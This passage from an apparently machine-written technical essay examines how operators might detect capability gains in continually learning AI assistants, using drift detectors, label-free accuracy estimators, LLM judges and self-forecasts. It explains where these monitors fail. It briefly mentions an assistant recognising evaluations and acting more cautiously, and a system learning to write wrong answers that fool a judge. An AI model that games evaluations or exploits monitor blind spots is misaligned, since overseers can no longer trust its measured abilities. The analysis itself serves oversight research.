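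A change in how often a rare kind of request appears has very little effect on MMD. If security questions rise from 1% to 3% of traffic and the rest keeps its mix, the MMD between the old and new traffic is exactly 2% of the MMD between security questions and everything else. For squared MMD, the figure is 0.04%. Detecting a difference this small would probably take thousands of requests. A large operator has that many, but could easily confuse the result with any other small change in what people ask.

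Singh found a similar result in tabular data with 14 features. When he raised one of them, age, by 5 to 20 years, MMD with its default kernel detected almost none of the shifts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, applied to each feature separately, detected the change on up to 90% of the days. He warns that MMD needs a carefully chosen kernel, since the default may miss a simple change in one place.

### How much real requests drift

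*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) is the largest measurement of drift in real requests to chatbots. It uses WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. The study compares the opening messages in English between periods from April 2023 to May 2024, between groups of users (by when they joined and how much they wrote), and between nine places such as California and Tokyo. This gives 192 pairs of training and test conditions.

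MAUVE measures the shift between two sets of prompts by comparing how they are spread across regions of an embedding space. A score near 0 means a large shift. Scores averaged 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.05 for prompts from different places. A company that opened its product to a new country could therefore see more embedding drift in a week than in a year of ordinary change, without any change in the system.

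To test whether drift mattered, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three small open models on prompts from each training condition, producing 81 models in all. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model that had the same base but was trained on prompts from the test condition. The models with mismatched training data lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the training and test prompts came from different user groups. In one case, a model trained on prompts from months 0 to 3 and tested on prompts from month 7 lost 53% of comparisons and tied 15%.

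These figures show that a rival with more suitable training data usually does better, not that 73% of the answers were bad or that any model became worse. The study treats drift as a warning of lower performance because its models were frozen once training ended. But if an assistant had learned from each month's users, it could have steadily improved during the same shift in prompts, and the MAUVE scores wouldn't rule this out. WildChat's users also had access to several OpenAI models, so the drift over time might partly be a reaction to the models themselves, which the scores can't separate from other causes.

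### When the encoder is the model that learns

An operator might prefer to take the vectors from inside the assistant, since the model computes them anyway and they reflect what it attends to. This makes little difference to the argument if the model is frozen. But if its weights change, the same sentence gets a different vector after each update. Comparing vectors saved during the safety test with today's would then show drift even if users had sent exactly the same requests.

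This sounds like the signal a safety assessor wants, but it mixes two causes, and an alarm wouldn't show whether the traffic or the model had changed. The operator can separate them by choosing what to encode:

- Running the old and new requests through the current model removes the effect of the update, so only a change in traffic remains.
- Running one stored set of requests through both the tested version and the current one removes the effect of traffic, so only the change in the model remains.

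The second procedure is the internal equivalent of comparing the two versions' answers on fixed prompts. Like the distance between two sets of weights, it can show a large change when no answer has changed. It also misses skills saved in notes unless the notes are in the text the model reads.

A detector can also keep learning without mistaking its own updates for drift. Wan and colleagues built one whose encoder trains on the incoming data, learning to place samples from the same short period close together and samples from distant periods far apart. The detector also adjusts its alarm threshold over time. It processes both of the periods it compares with the current encoder, so changes in the encoder don't look like drift. But because it compares neighbouring periods, it can miss a change that builds up slowly, as a comparison of consecutive checkpoints can. It is also a separate network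 that takes only the data stream as input, so it has no information about what the deployed model has learned.

### Comparisons of input detectors and error detectors

If input detectors can't register a change in the answers, error detectors seem the obvious alternative. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, which they described as the first such comparison. They tested five error detectors, including DDM and ADWIN, and three input detectors. One of the input detectors, kdqTrees, divides the space of inputs into cells and compares how two samples fill them, much as PSI does with bins. The tests used three synthetic datasets, each generated ten times with a known change, and two real datasets.

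ADWIN detected every abrupt change in the synthetic data and gave no false alarms, while DDM missed every change. The data-based detectors that missed none gave false alarms on 10% to 41% of the unchanged batches, and on one dataset six of the seven versions of kdqTrees missed every change. When the change was gradual and took 10,000 cases or more, the false-alarm rate of the error-based detectors rose as high as 100%, while that of the data-based detectors stayed roughly the same.

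Results on real data were worse. A test on flight-delay records had only two unchanged batches, a Wednesday and a Thursday. The best detector gave a false alarm on one of them, and most gave false alarms on both. Two batches allow only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, but the results led Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues to doubt that error-based detectors were usable in practice.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, ran a more careful comparison. They shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted a change at a random point, repeating this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. They ranked 14 detectors by how accurately each found the change. They included two versions of one method, ABCD, one using the classifier's errors and the other, ABCD(X), using only the inputs.

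When the change scrambled the order of the input features, ABCD(X) ranked first on every dataset. When the change gave all the cases in one class the label of another, its average rank was 13.1 out of 14, while the version that monitored errors averaged 3.6. The label swap is the closest thing in these benchmarks to a system that learns while its traffic stays the same, because in both cases the inputs are unchanged and only the answers differ, either the correct ones or the system's own. ABCD(X) also ranked poorly, averaging 12.7, when the change removed all cases in which one feature was above its median, so an input detector can miss even a change in the inputs if it affects a single feature.

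*What Changed?*, a preprint by Oda (2026), shows an equally sharp split. Oda used streams of 20,000 cases with a change halfway through, as well as streams with no change. The table gives results at the detectors' default settings. The Page–Hinkley test is related to CUSUM, and D3 trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

| Detector | What it reads | False-alarm rate | Changes missed |
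|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Errors | 18% | 60% on one type of stream |
| DDM | Errors | 65% | 5% |
| Page–Hinkley | Errors | 13% | 5% |
| D3 | Inputs | 0% | All changes in the correct answers |

Oda proposes a monitor that measures both how far the inputs have moved and how far the relation between inputs and answers has moved. The second measure is zero in principle if only the inputs changed. The monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs, but Oda designed the benchmark as well as the method, and he calculates that this result is still compatible with an error rate of about 9%. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) calls the evaluation of drift detectors "poorly standardized and conceptually fragile", so it would be unwise to rely on the exact rates from any of these studies. But the studies agree that detectors limited to the inputs miss changes in the answers.

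Oda's method takes pairs of inputs and correct answers, but it might also be useful for learning systems if an operator substituted the system's own answers, a use he doesn't discuss. The second number would then show whether the system responds differently to the same kinds of request, even while the traffic is changing, and the operator would need no labels. Like the other distance measures, the method wouldn't show whether the change was for better or worse, and its classifiers would have to handle long texts instead of simple categories. The operator would also be looking for the gain in the system's answers rather than in the inputs.

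### Whether users' demand gives a gain away

Defenders of input monitoring can answer that traffic usually changes when a system improves. If an assistant becomes good at finding security flaws, some users will notice and bring it more security work, so the share of those requests will rise. That rise would be a sign of the new capability. This is a serious argument because it meets the main objection to direct testing, that someone has to decide in advance which abilities to test.

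There is some evidence that people change their requests after an upgrade. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines chat logs of users who had several sessions with GPT-3.5 and then several with GPT-4. By their last GPT-3.5 sessions, these users' way of expressing themselves had settled, with differences between sessions close to zero. After they switched, the difference rose to between 0.1 and 0.2, about the level seen when a typical user first explores a chatbot. The change is statistically significant, but its size suggests it may reflect unfamiliarity with a new model as much as the new model's greater ability.

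*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which people tried to reproduce a target image with one of two image generators, DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3. Those with DALL-E 3 were more likely to reuse or refine their earlier prompts. The researchers suggest that people did this after discovering that the model could handle detailed instructions. Users seem to adapt to a better model within a few attempts. The experiment shows how people rephrase a request, but it can't show whether they bring new kinds of work, because everyone had the same kind of task.

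Both studies also concern a switch from one model to another. The GPT-4 users had chosen to try a new model, which gave them a good reason to explore. A system that learns a little every day has no launch date to prompt that exploration. Someone who asked for help with an exploit in March and got useless code has no particular reason to ask again in June, and people who have settled into a routine may keep asking for what worked before.

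A gain can also reduce demand. Suppose that debugging makes up 30% of an assistant's messages, and that fixing a bug takes five messages on average. If the assistant improves and needs only two, debugging drops to about 15% of the messages, and the PSI is about 0.14, which exceeds the threshold for an investigation. A gain in everyday work can therefore show up in the inputs more clearly than a threefold rise in security questions. But the index would be the same if the assistant had become so bad at debugging that users gave up after two messages.

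Demand also often changes for other reasons. A widely reported software flaw or a marketing campaign aimed at security firms would lead many people to ask their assistants security questions. The WildChat results suggest that new users and new countries can have a much larger effect than the passage of time. An operator can rule out some of these causes by following the same people from month to month, as the GPT-4 study did, instead of comparing all traffic, but this would leave out anyone who joined because of the new ability.

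Even a true signal would come late, because somebody has to try the new ability, find that it works and use it again, and others have to follow. If the share of security questions doubled every month from 1%, it would take more than two and a half months to reach the 6.3% at which the PSI crosses 0.1. A separate count of security requests would show the rise much sooner, since in a sample of 10,000 it would go from about 100 to 200 in the first month. But the operator would have to choose that category in advance. The PSI also needs its bins chosen in advance, because its formula divides by each bin's expected share, which therefore can't be zero. A kind of request that nobody made during the reference period has to go into an existing bin, where it may go unnoticed among ordinary requests.

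When an entirely new kind of work does become common enough to notice, the most sensible response may be that of Oda's monitor. If recent inputs barely overlap with the reference data, it labels the two "incomparable" and does not report that the relation between inputs and answers is intact. Requests unlike anything in a learning assistant's safety assessment are a good reason to retest it, whether or not the system has changed, because the old results never covered that work.

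Demand is a particularly poor guide to whether a system has gained a dangerous ability. Anyone who wants to misuse an assistant needs only a few successful answers. If a million requests a week normally include about 100 for exploits, a dozen more from one attacker are well within ordinary variation. Recorded demand may also understate interest, because some people may have stopped asking after the assistant refused them. An ability that no user has tried produces no requests, however long the system has had it.

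## Whether accuracy can be estimated without labels once the model has changed

If users keep sending the same requests, a capability gain can only show in what the system does with them, and counting its errors requires correct answers (labels). Mougan Navarro (2025) writes in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that accuracy is often impossible to calculate without labels. It can be estimated instead, and for a fixed model some label-free estimates are quite good.

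### Average thresholded confidence

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, turn confidence into an accuracy estimate with a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Run the model on labelled cases and measure its error rate.
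2. Find the confidence threshold *t* at which the share of those cases below *t* equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on new, unlabelled cases. The share that falls below *t* is the estimated error rate.

Suppose the model gets 200 of 1,000 labelled cases wrong. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) then sets its threshold just above the confidence of the 200 least confident answers. If 300 of the next 1,000 answers fall below that threshold, ATC estimates that 30% are wrong.

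The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. If only 140 of the 200 answers below it are wrong, then 60 right answers are below it and 60 wrong ones are above it. The two groups cancel out, so the estimate is accurate on new data as long as they remain equal in size.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with earlier methods on image and text classifiers. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. "Average confidence" uses the model's mean confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. "Disagreement" measures how often two separately trained copies give different answers. The ATC column uses a variant that replaces the highest probability with a measure of how spread out all the probabilities are.

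| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other collections of ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and similar damage | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, subgroups absent from training | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its errors were much larger for subgroups the model had not seen in training. It was off by 7 to 18 points on the four datasets with such subgroups.

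### Results on language models

A language model assigns probabilities to every word or word fragment as it writes, so it has no single confidence value. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, measure how spread out these probabilities are at each step and summarise the spread across the whole answer in a few statistics. They train a small classifier on labelled answers to predict from these statistics whether an answer is right, then average its predictions over a set of questions.

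They tested nine models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on ten sets of mathematics and science questions. When the classifier was trained on one easy set and one hard set, its estimates for the other eight sets were off by 3 points on average for the best model and 15 for the worst. Training on a single set was much less reliable, with a median error of 20 to 27 points depending on the model. With four sets, the median error was 6 to 16 points. The best version of ATC, a simpler method, had a median error of 8 points over all the training choices, compared with 13 for the trained classifier in its default form. An error of 8 points is nearly as large as a gain from 80% to 90%, which most operators would want to know about.

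The estimates for whole sets were often accurate even when the classifier could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because its mistakes averaged out. This works only with many cases. On open-ended chat, where Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used another model's scores in place of correct answers, the method worked for only four of the nine models.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports progress. When the language of the questions changed, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 with its method and 0.14 with the model's word probabilities used directly. The paper notes that a change in the data voids the method's formal guarantee, and its results suggest that the link between word probabilities and consistent answers varies across datasets.

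That link also varies between models. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro fitted a separate classifier for each model. With the same training sets, the error was 8 points for the smaller of two Qwen3 models and 13 for the larger. If models from one family differ this much, an estimator fitted before an update may well be wrong afterwards.

### Why no estimator works for every kind of change

Garg and colleagues prove that any estimate of accuracy without labels depends on an assumption. Suppose an operator knows how common each new input is and everything about the labelled data, including the exact relation between inputs and answers. The operator still can't work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs unless this knowledge also determines the relation between those inputs and their correct answers.

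The proof uses a task with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two different relations between inputs and answers, *p* and *p′*, that both fit everything the operator knows. Answer 1 is more likely under *p* than under *p′* on some inputs and less likely on others. A classifier that answers 0 on the first group and 1 on the second is more likely to be wrong under *p* on all of these inputs, so its error rate is higher under *p* than under *p′*. But the operator has the same evidence in both cases, so no calculation from that evidence can give the correct error rate for both.

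A simple example shows how much this can matter. A clinic's classifier calls patients healthy if a blood marker is low. In the labelled data half the patients are ill, and the marker is low in 90% of the healthy and 30% of the ill. The marker is therefore low in 60% of patients, and the classifier is wrong about 20% of them. Later the share with a low marker rises to 78%. There are two possible explanations:

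- If a low marker means the same as before, so that the same proportion of patients with it are ill, the error rate is now about 22%.
- If illness has become rarer, while the marker behaves as before in ill and healthy people, the error rate is 14%.

The classifier has become worse in one case and better in the other, and the clinic can't tell which has happened from the blood results alone. Garg and colleagues conclude that a method that is right under one of these assumptions must be wrong under the other. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists further assumptions researchers have proposed and also states that some assumption is always necessary. Text adds another difficulty, according to *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026), because the data may shift in ways a language model can't detect from the words.

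ATC assumes that the threshold carries over to the new data. Garg and colleagues prove that it does in a simplified task where the proportions of two groups of cases change but the cases within each group stay the same. If the cases within the groups move closer to the boundary between the two answers, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### When the model changes and the data do not

Garg and colleagues state that they hold the classifier fixed, and they vary only the data in their experiments. In a learning system, the classifier changes. Suppose an assistant gets 80% of a set of questions right when its operator fits the threshold. The assistant then learns, and the operator applies the same threshold to the same questions.

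| What the update changed | True accuracy | Answers above the threshold | ATC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| More answers are right, confidence is the same | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence is higher, the answers are the same | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| More answers are right, but the assistant is more cautious | 90% | 70% | 70% |

In the second row, ATC misses a gain of ten points. In the third, it estimates a gain that did not occur, and in the fourth it shows a loss when the assistant has improved. Accuracy and confidence will often rise together, because training that improves a model at a task tends to make it more confident in its answers. But an operator who sees only the estimate can't tell a real gain from the false one in the third row.

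A model's confidence can change while its accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which changes its confidence but none of its answers. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, it reduced the error of the average-confidence estimate on other ImageNet collections from 18.1 to 6.0 points, so the estimates must have moved by at least 12 points on average with no change in accuracy. Similarly, if people accept confident suggestions more readily, a system that trains on their acceptances may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

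The impossibility proof does not explain these failures. In the example, the questions and their correct answers have not changed, so the old labelled data are enough to determine the accuracy of any classifier, including the updated one. ATC gives the wrong estimate because it uses the labels only once, to set a threshold for the earlier version.

### D3M, which monitors disagreement

Some later methods raise alarms instead of estimating accuracy. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It applies to classifiers whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. The classifier averages over this range to get its official answer, and sampling from the range gives alternatives.

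Before release, the developer takes a batch of unlabelled cases like those in training, draws many alternative sets of answers, and records the highest rate at which any set differs from the model's official answers. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal. After release, D3M computes the same rate for each new batch and raises an alarm if it falls in, say, the top 10% of the rates recorded before release. The idea is that the alternatives diverge most on inputs that make the model unreliable.

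The test has only one direction, because an unusually low rate of disagreement never triggers an alarm. With the false-alarm limit at 10%, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often it detected changes that were known to harm the model:

| Data | Batches of 10 cases | Batches of 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 69% |
| A rebuilt version of a standard image test | 40% | 74% |
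| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 99% |

The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for the heart records at 50 cases. An older method, Detectron, detected more of the changes in the first two datasets at that sample size, but it needs the training data and must fine-tune a model during monitoring.

D3M also tends to ignore harmless change. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. The model's performance barely fell in later years, and D3M gave few false alarms. When they trained the model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added patients of other ages, performance dropped and D3M detected the change.

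D3M does not modify the deployed model, and its record of normal disagreement describes that model. If the model itself learns, the outcome depends on what the operator does with the record. If the operator draws up a new record after each update, the gain becomes part of the baseline. If the operator keeps the old record and the updated model's alternatives agree more often, the disagreement rate falls and D3M raises no alarm. The operator could also keep a frozen copy of the old model and compare its alternatives with the new answers. Every question that the system has learned to answer correctly would then add to the disagreement, and D3M could report a deterioration because the system had improved.

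### Predicting errors from the inputs

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) extends a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that compares a model's errors after release with those measured before release and raises an alarm only if errors have risen. The extended version does not need labels after release, because a second model, the error estimator, predicts from each input how wrong the deployed model will be.

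The estimator can be quite inaccurate, since it only has to rank cases roughly from low error to high. The operator uses labelled data to set two thresholds, one that defines a high error and one above which the estimator flags a case. The operator chooses them to catch as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of wrong flags below a limit, such as 20%. After release, the test tracks the share of cases flagged, subtracts the share of wrong flags found in the labelled data, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds its pre-release level by more than the margin for uncertainty.

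Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of changes in four tabular datasets and compared this test with a simpler one that treats the predicted errors as if they were real. Their test caught 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler test caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. They also trained models to predict income from one state's 2014 census data and ran them on other states and years. On that data, their test caught 48% of the harmful changes with 1.9% false alarms, while the simpler test caught 1%.

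All of these experiments test for a rise in error. The method is even less suited to a model that learns, because the estimator predicts errors from the input alone. If the inputs stay the same, its predictions do too, whether the deployed model has improved, declined or been replaced.

It can also raise an alarm about a system that has improved. Suppose the assistant gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, and the estimator flags 200 questions, of which 165 are wrong. The other 35 errors are among the 800 unflagged questions. The assistant then learns to answer 100 of those 165 correctly, which raises its accuracy to 90%. Users notice and bring it more questions of the flagged kind, which rise from 20% to 35% of traffic. The true error rate is now about 14%, lower than the original 20%. But the test takes the new flag rate of 35%, subtracts the original 3.5% of questions that were flagged wrongly,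 and gets an estimated error rate of 31.5%. The same calculation originally gave 16.5%, so the test reports that the change was harmful.

Amoukou and colleagues prove that their test limits false alarms if wrong flags don't become more common than in the labelled data. They find that realistic changes in the data break this condition only slightly. In the example, the model's learning breaks it, since 135 of the 200 flagged questions now have correct answers, up from 35.

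### Judges that do not change with the system

The methods so far rely on the deployed model or on a predictor fitted to its old errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises estimators that use only the model under evaluation, because a model's predictions become biased when the data shift. It proposes adding a second, broadly trained model. For a learning system, a second model also helps because it stays the same when the system changes and assesses the new answers themselves.

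A judge makes mistakes, but an operator can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that most existing corrections become biased if the system's accuracy differs from its accuracy when the operator calibrated the judge. One correction avoids this because it uses only the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the system's accuracy is θ, the share of answers that the judge approves is

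s = 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ), so θ = (s − 0.2)/0.7.

The judge approves 76% of answers when the model's accuracy is 80%, and 83% when it is 90%. An operator who sees approval rise from 76% to 83% can therefore calculate, without labelling any new answers, that accuracy rose by ten points. In the paper's simulations, this correction stayed unbiased when true accuracy was 50% and calibration accuracy ranged from 25% to 75%.

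Of the methods that need no new labels, this is the best suited to a changing model, but it depends on the judge's two approval rates staying the same. A system that learns from users' approval may become better at writing wrong answers that look right. If the judge now approves 35% of the wrong answers and accuracy is still 80%, approval rises to 79% and the formula gives about 84%. The operator can check the two rates by labelling some of the new answers, but the estimate then requires new labels. The correction is also useless if the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones on the task, because the two rates are then equal and the formula divides by zero.

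### Running the updated system on old cases

The operator can avoid much of this problem by rerunning the labelled questions from the safety assessment on the updated system. The correct answers are already on file, so the rerun needs no new labels and no assumption about confidence. The operator has to run the whole system, including its memory.

If the tested version got 800 of 1,000 kept cases right and the current version gets 900, accuracy on those cases has risen by exactly ten points. Ten points is also an estimate of the gain on the whole task, but with a margin of error. If the current version corrects 130 of the earlier errors and gets 30 cases wrong that the tested version got right, that margin is about 2.4 points either way at 95% confidence, much smaller than ATC's typical 8-point error on language models.

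Part of any difference between the old and new model will be noise. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested whether training had changed which questions their models could solve. They sampled several answers to each question before and after training, and each time labelled the question solvable or not. On average 4.5% of the labels changed, but resampling an unchanged model would have changed about 5.4%.

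A rerun has two further problems when the system learns. First, the system may have learned the test cases. This risk is greater here because operators often get labels from the same user corrections that the system learns from, so they have to keep the test cases out of live use. Second, correct answers can go out of date. If doctors revise the threshold for diabetes and a diagnostic system learns the new one, it will score worse on cases labelled under the old threshold, even though it has adapted correctly.

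Rerunning the kept cases also lets the operator recalibrate ATC for the updated system. The operator can measure the system's error rate on those cases, fit a new threshold to its new confidence values, and apply that threshold to unlabelled traffic. This gives an accuracy estimate for new requests of a similar kind, which the rerun alone can't provide. ATC's original assumption about the data still applies, so the estimate is least reliable for kinds of case missing from the kept set.

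A hospital with one system and one task probably only needs to rerun its labelled cases regularly. But the operator of a general-purpose assistant has labelled cases for only a few of its tasks, and rerunning them doesn't measure accuracy on the rest. The impossibility proof applies in full to those other tasks, because the labelled data don't determine the correct answers to kinds of questions they don't contain.

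### Whether a system can forecast its own successes

A system's own forecast of what it can solve would not require correct answers for the task in question. Yang and colleagues trained language models to make such forecasts. The model reads each question and chooses whether to attempt it or pass it to a stronger system. To create the training labels, they had the model answer each question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

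Without training, the models were overconfident. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose to attempt all 722 problems in a set of Python exercises but solved only 68% of them in a single attempt. Yang and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their choices matched the labels. They scored the forecasts with macro F1, which weights both choices equally and is 1 for perfect forecasts. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.80, with almost no loss of problem-solving ability. Sampling five answers to each question and checking whether they agreed did nearly as well, at 0.78, but took more computation.

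Some of this forecasting skill carried over to other subjects, which is the most useful result for an operator without labels. After Qwen3-4B was trained to forecast its success on science questions, its forecasting score on Python exercises rose from 0.41 to 0.63, even though it had no such training on programming. The forecasts were also partly specific to each model. They tracked the model's own success rate on the exercises more closely than that of an unrelated model, with partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32 against 0.04 to 0.09. An operator could therefore give the tested version and the current one the same exploit tasks and compare how many each chooses to attempt, without writing solutions or checking whether an exploit worked.

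However, the forecasts have to stay accurate as the model learns, and the evidence on this is mixed. When Yang and colleagues used supervised training, which teaches the model to copy the labels, Qwen3-4B lost about four-fifths of its ability on science questions. Its forecasts increasingly matched the labels from before the training, although it could no longer solve many of those questions. With reinforcement learning, the forecasts still matched the model's ability, but that ability had hardly changed, so this doesn't show that they would follow a large gain. In another test, they paired the smallest Qwen3 model with a forecaster trained for a larger one, and the pair attempted 11 percentage points more questions than the small model could solve. With its own forecaster, the gap was 0.3 points. An assistant that keeps learning after its forecasting skill is fixed would have the opposite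 mismatch, with more ability than its forecasts reflect, and would probably underestimate itself.

Keeping the forecasts current requires retraining on fresh labels, which must come from questions with known answers. Those questions can be from other subjects, but a score of 0.63 on an unfamiliar subject means many wrong forecasts. Saved skills are a further complication, which the study doesn't cover. If the system loads a skill file only when it starts a task, a forecast made from the question alone might not account for the file.

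A forecast also mixes ability with willingness. An assistant trained to refuse requests for exploits may not attempt them whether or not it could succeed, and the CodeBot that learns to recognise an evaluation and behave more cautiously might attempt fewer tasks when tested. For a dangerous skill, a forecast is therefore more useful when it rises. If the share of a set of exploit tasks that the assistant attempts rises from 5% to 60%, its developer has good reason to run those tasks and see how many it solves. If the share stays at 5%, the developer can't tell whether the assistant lacks the skill, misjudges its own ability, or declines to use it.

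## Whether results on monitored tasks reveal ability on unmonitored ones

An operator can measure success on everyday work by labelling some of it or rerunning old cases, but has no results for tasks nobody thought to score. A gain on those tasks might still show up in the scored results if abilities tend to rise together. For example, an assistant that had become good at exploits would also do better at routine coding, where the mirrored test, which raises an alarm when errors fall, could detect the improvement. If abilities change separately, the mirrored test can detect gains only on the tasks it scores.

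### How much of a gain has to spill over

Suppose one task makes up 0.1% of an assistant's traffic, and the assistant's success rate on it rises from 10% to 60%. If nothing else changes, overall success rises by 0.001 × 50, or 0.05 percentage points. If the assistant succeeds at 90% of everything else, its overall success rate rises from 89.92% to 89.97%. To have a good chance of telling these rates apart, the operator would need nearly six million labelled requests from before the change and as many from after it, whereas twenty attempts at the task itself would be enough to detect the improvement.

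Collecting millions of labels wouldn't settle the matter, because ordinary changes in the mix of requests shift the overall success rate just as much. If easy requests succeed 95% of the time and harder ones 85%, the overall rate rises by the same 0.05 percentage points when one request in two hundred switches from hard to easy.

The calculation changes if the gain also improves the rest of the assistant's work. Let *w* be the task's share of traffic, *g* the gain on it, and *r* the spill-over, meaning the fraction of the gain that also appears on everything else. Overall success then changes by

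ΔS = w·g + (1 − w)·r·g

With the numbers above, a spill-over of 2% raises overall success by about one point, and a spill-over of 10% raises it by about five. A mirrored test with a one-point tolerance would therefore work with very little spill-over, provided the everyday tasks still had room to improve.

Spill-over can also be negative. At −10%, overall success falls by about five points, and an ordinary drift detector would flag a decline in the assistant's performance. The operator would retrain it or look for a fault, with no sign that it had learned something new.

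### One factor behind most benchmark scores

The best evidence that abilities rise together comes from comparing models. The research organisation Epoch AI ranked models on pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on the other about three times in four. The median was only modestly higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

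Factor analysis is used to find a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between test scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) attributes 65.6% of the variance in twelve tests to one general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors instead, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component accounts for about half the variance in the data behind Epoch's capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The shares differ partly because the analyses used different models and tests.

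A correlation of 0.73 implies that a model one standard deviation better on one benchmark is, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations better on another. If a learning system improved in the same pattern, spill-over would be far above the 2% or 10% that a mirrored test needs, and a jump from 10% to 60% on exploits should be obvious in routine coding.

### Why the pattern may not hold for one system

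These analyses compare different models, many released years apart. Epoch AI warns that general capability correlates strongly with release date and training computation, so benchmarks covering a wide range of dates tend to agree. One of its series runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank the same way on almost any test. Across a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older, but teaching a child to read doesn't make her feet grow. An assistant that learns by saving notes keeps the same base model, so the release date and training computation that drive the correlation stay fixed.

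Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor, and both would produce much the same benchmark scores. In what it calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all.

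Epoch AI's evidence tilts slightly towards the contingent world. After the general factor, models score higher on the next component in the data if they are good at agentic tasks (carrying out multi-step work with tools) and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that skill at agentic coding doesn't bring exceptional mathematical ability, but it calls the evidence "not very strong", and the component is only borderline significant.

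Abilities may improve together because they are inherently linked, or only because developers work on them together. The difference matters more for a learning system than for a new release, because a developer preparing a release can work on every ability at once, while a deployed assistant learns from whatever its users bring. If abilities are not inherently linked, an assistant whose users are mostly security researchers would improve at security and little else. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low on its index even if they are very capable in their field.

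### Forgetting old tasks while learning new ones

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, May 2026) tests the question more directly, using agents that learn by rewriting their workflow, saving skills, updating their weights or keeping a memory. Each agent learned one kind of task, then another, and the researchers then retested it on the first. They compared ordinary learning with a version that protects whatever the earlier tasks depended on.

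| How the agent learns | Order of tasks | Earlier tasks, ordinary learning | Earlier tasks, protected learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple, then complex customer service | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills (GPT-5 nano) | Algebra, geometry, number theory | 84.3% on algebra | 85.9% on algebra |
| Weights (Llama 3.2 3B) | Anatomy, biochemistry, dentistry | 68.9% on anatomy | 70.3% on anatomy |
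| Memory (average of six tests) | Three areas of mathematics, then geometry | 81.6% | 83.3% |

All these scores were taken after learning, so the eleven-point gap in the first row measures the benefit of protection, and the loss from learning could be larger or smaller. The memory average was 83.9% before the agent moved on to geometry, so ordinary learning lowered it by 2.3 points. This loss is small, and the memory experiments used a single random seed.

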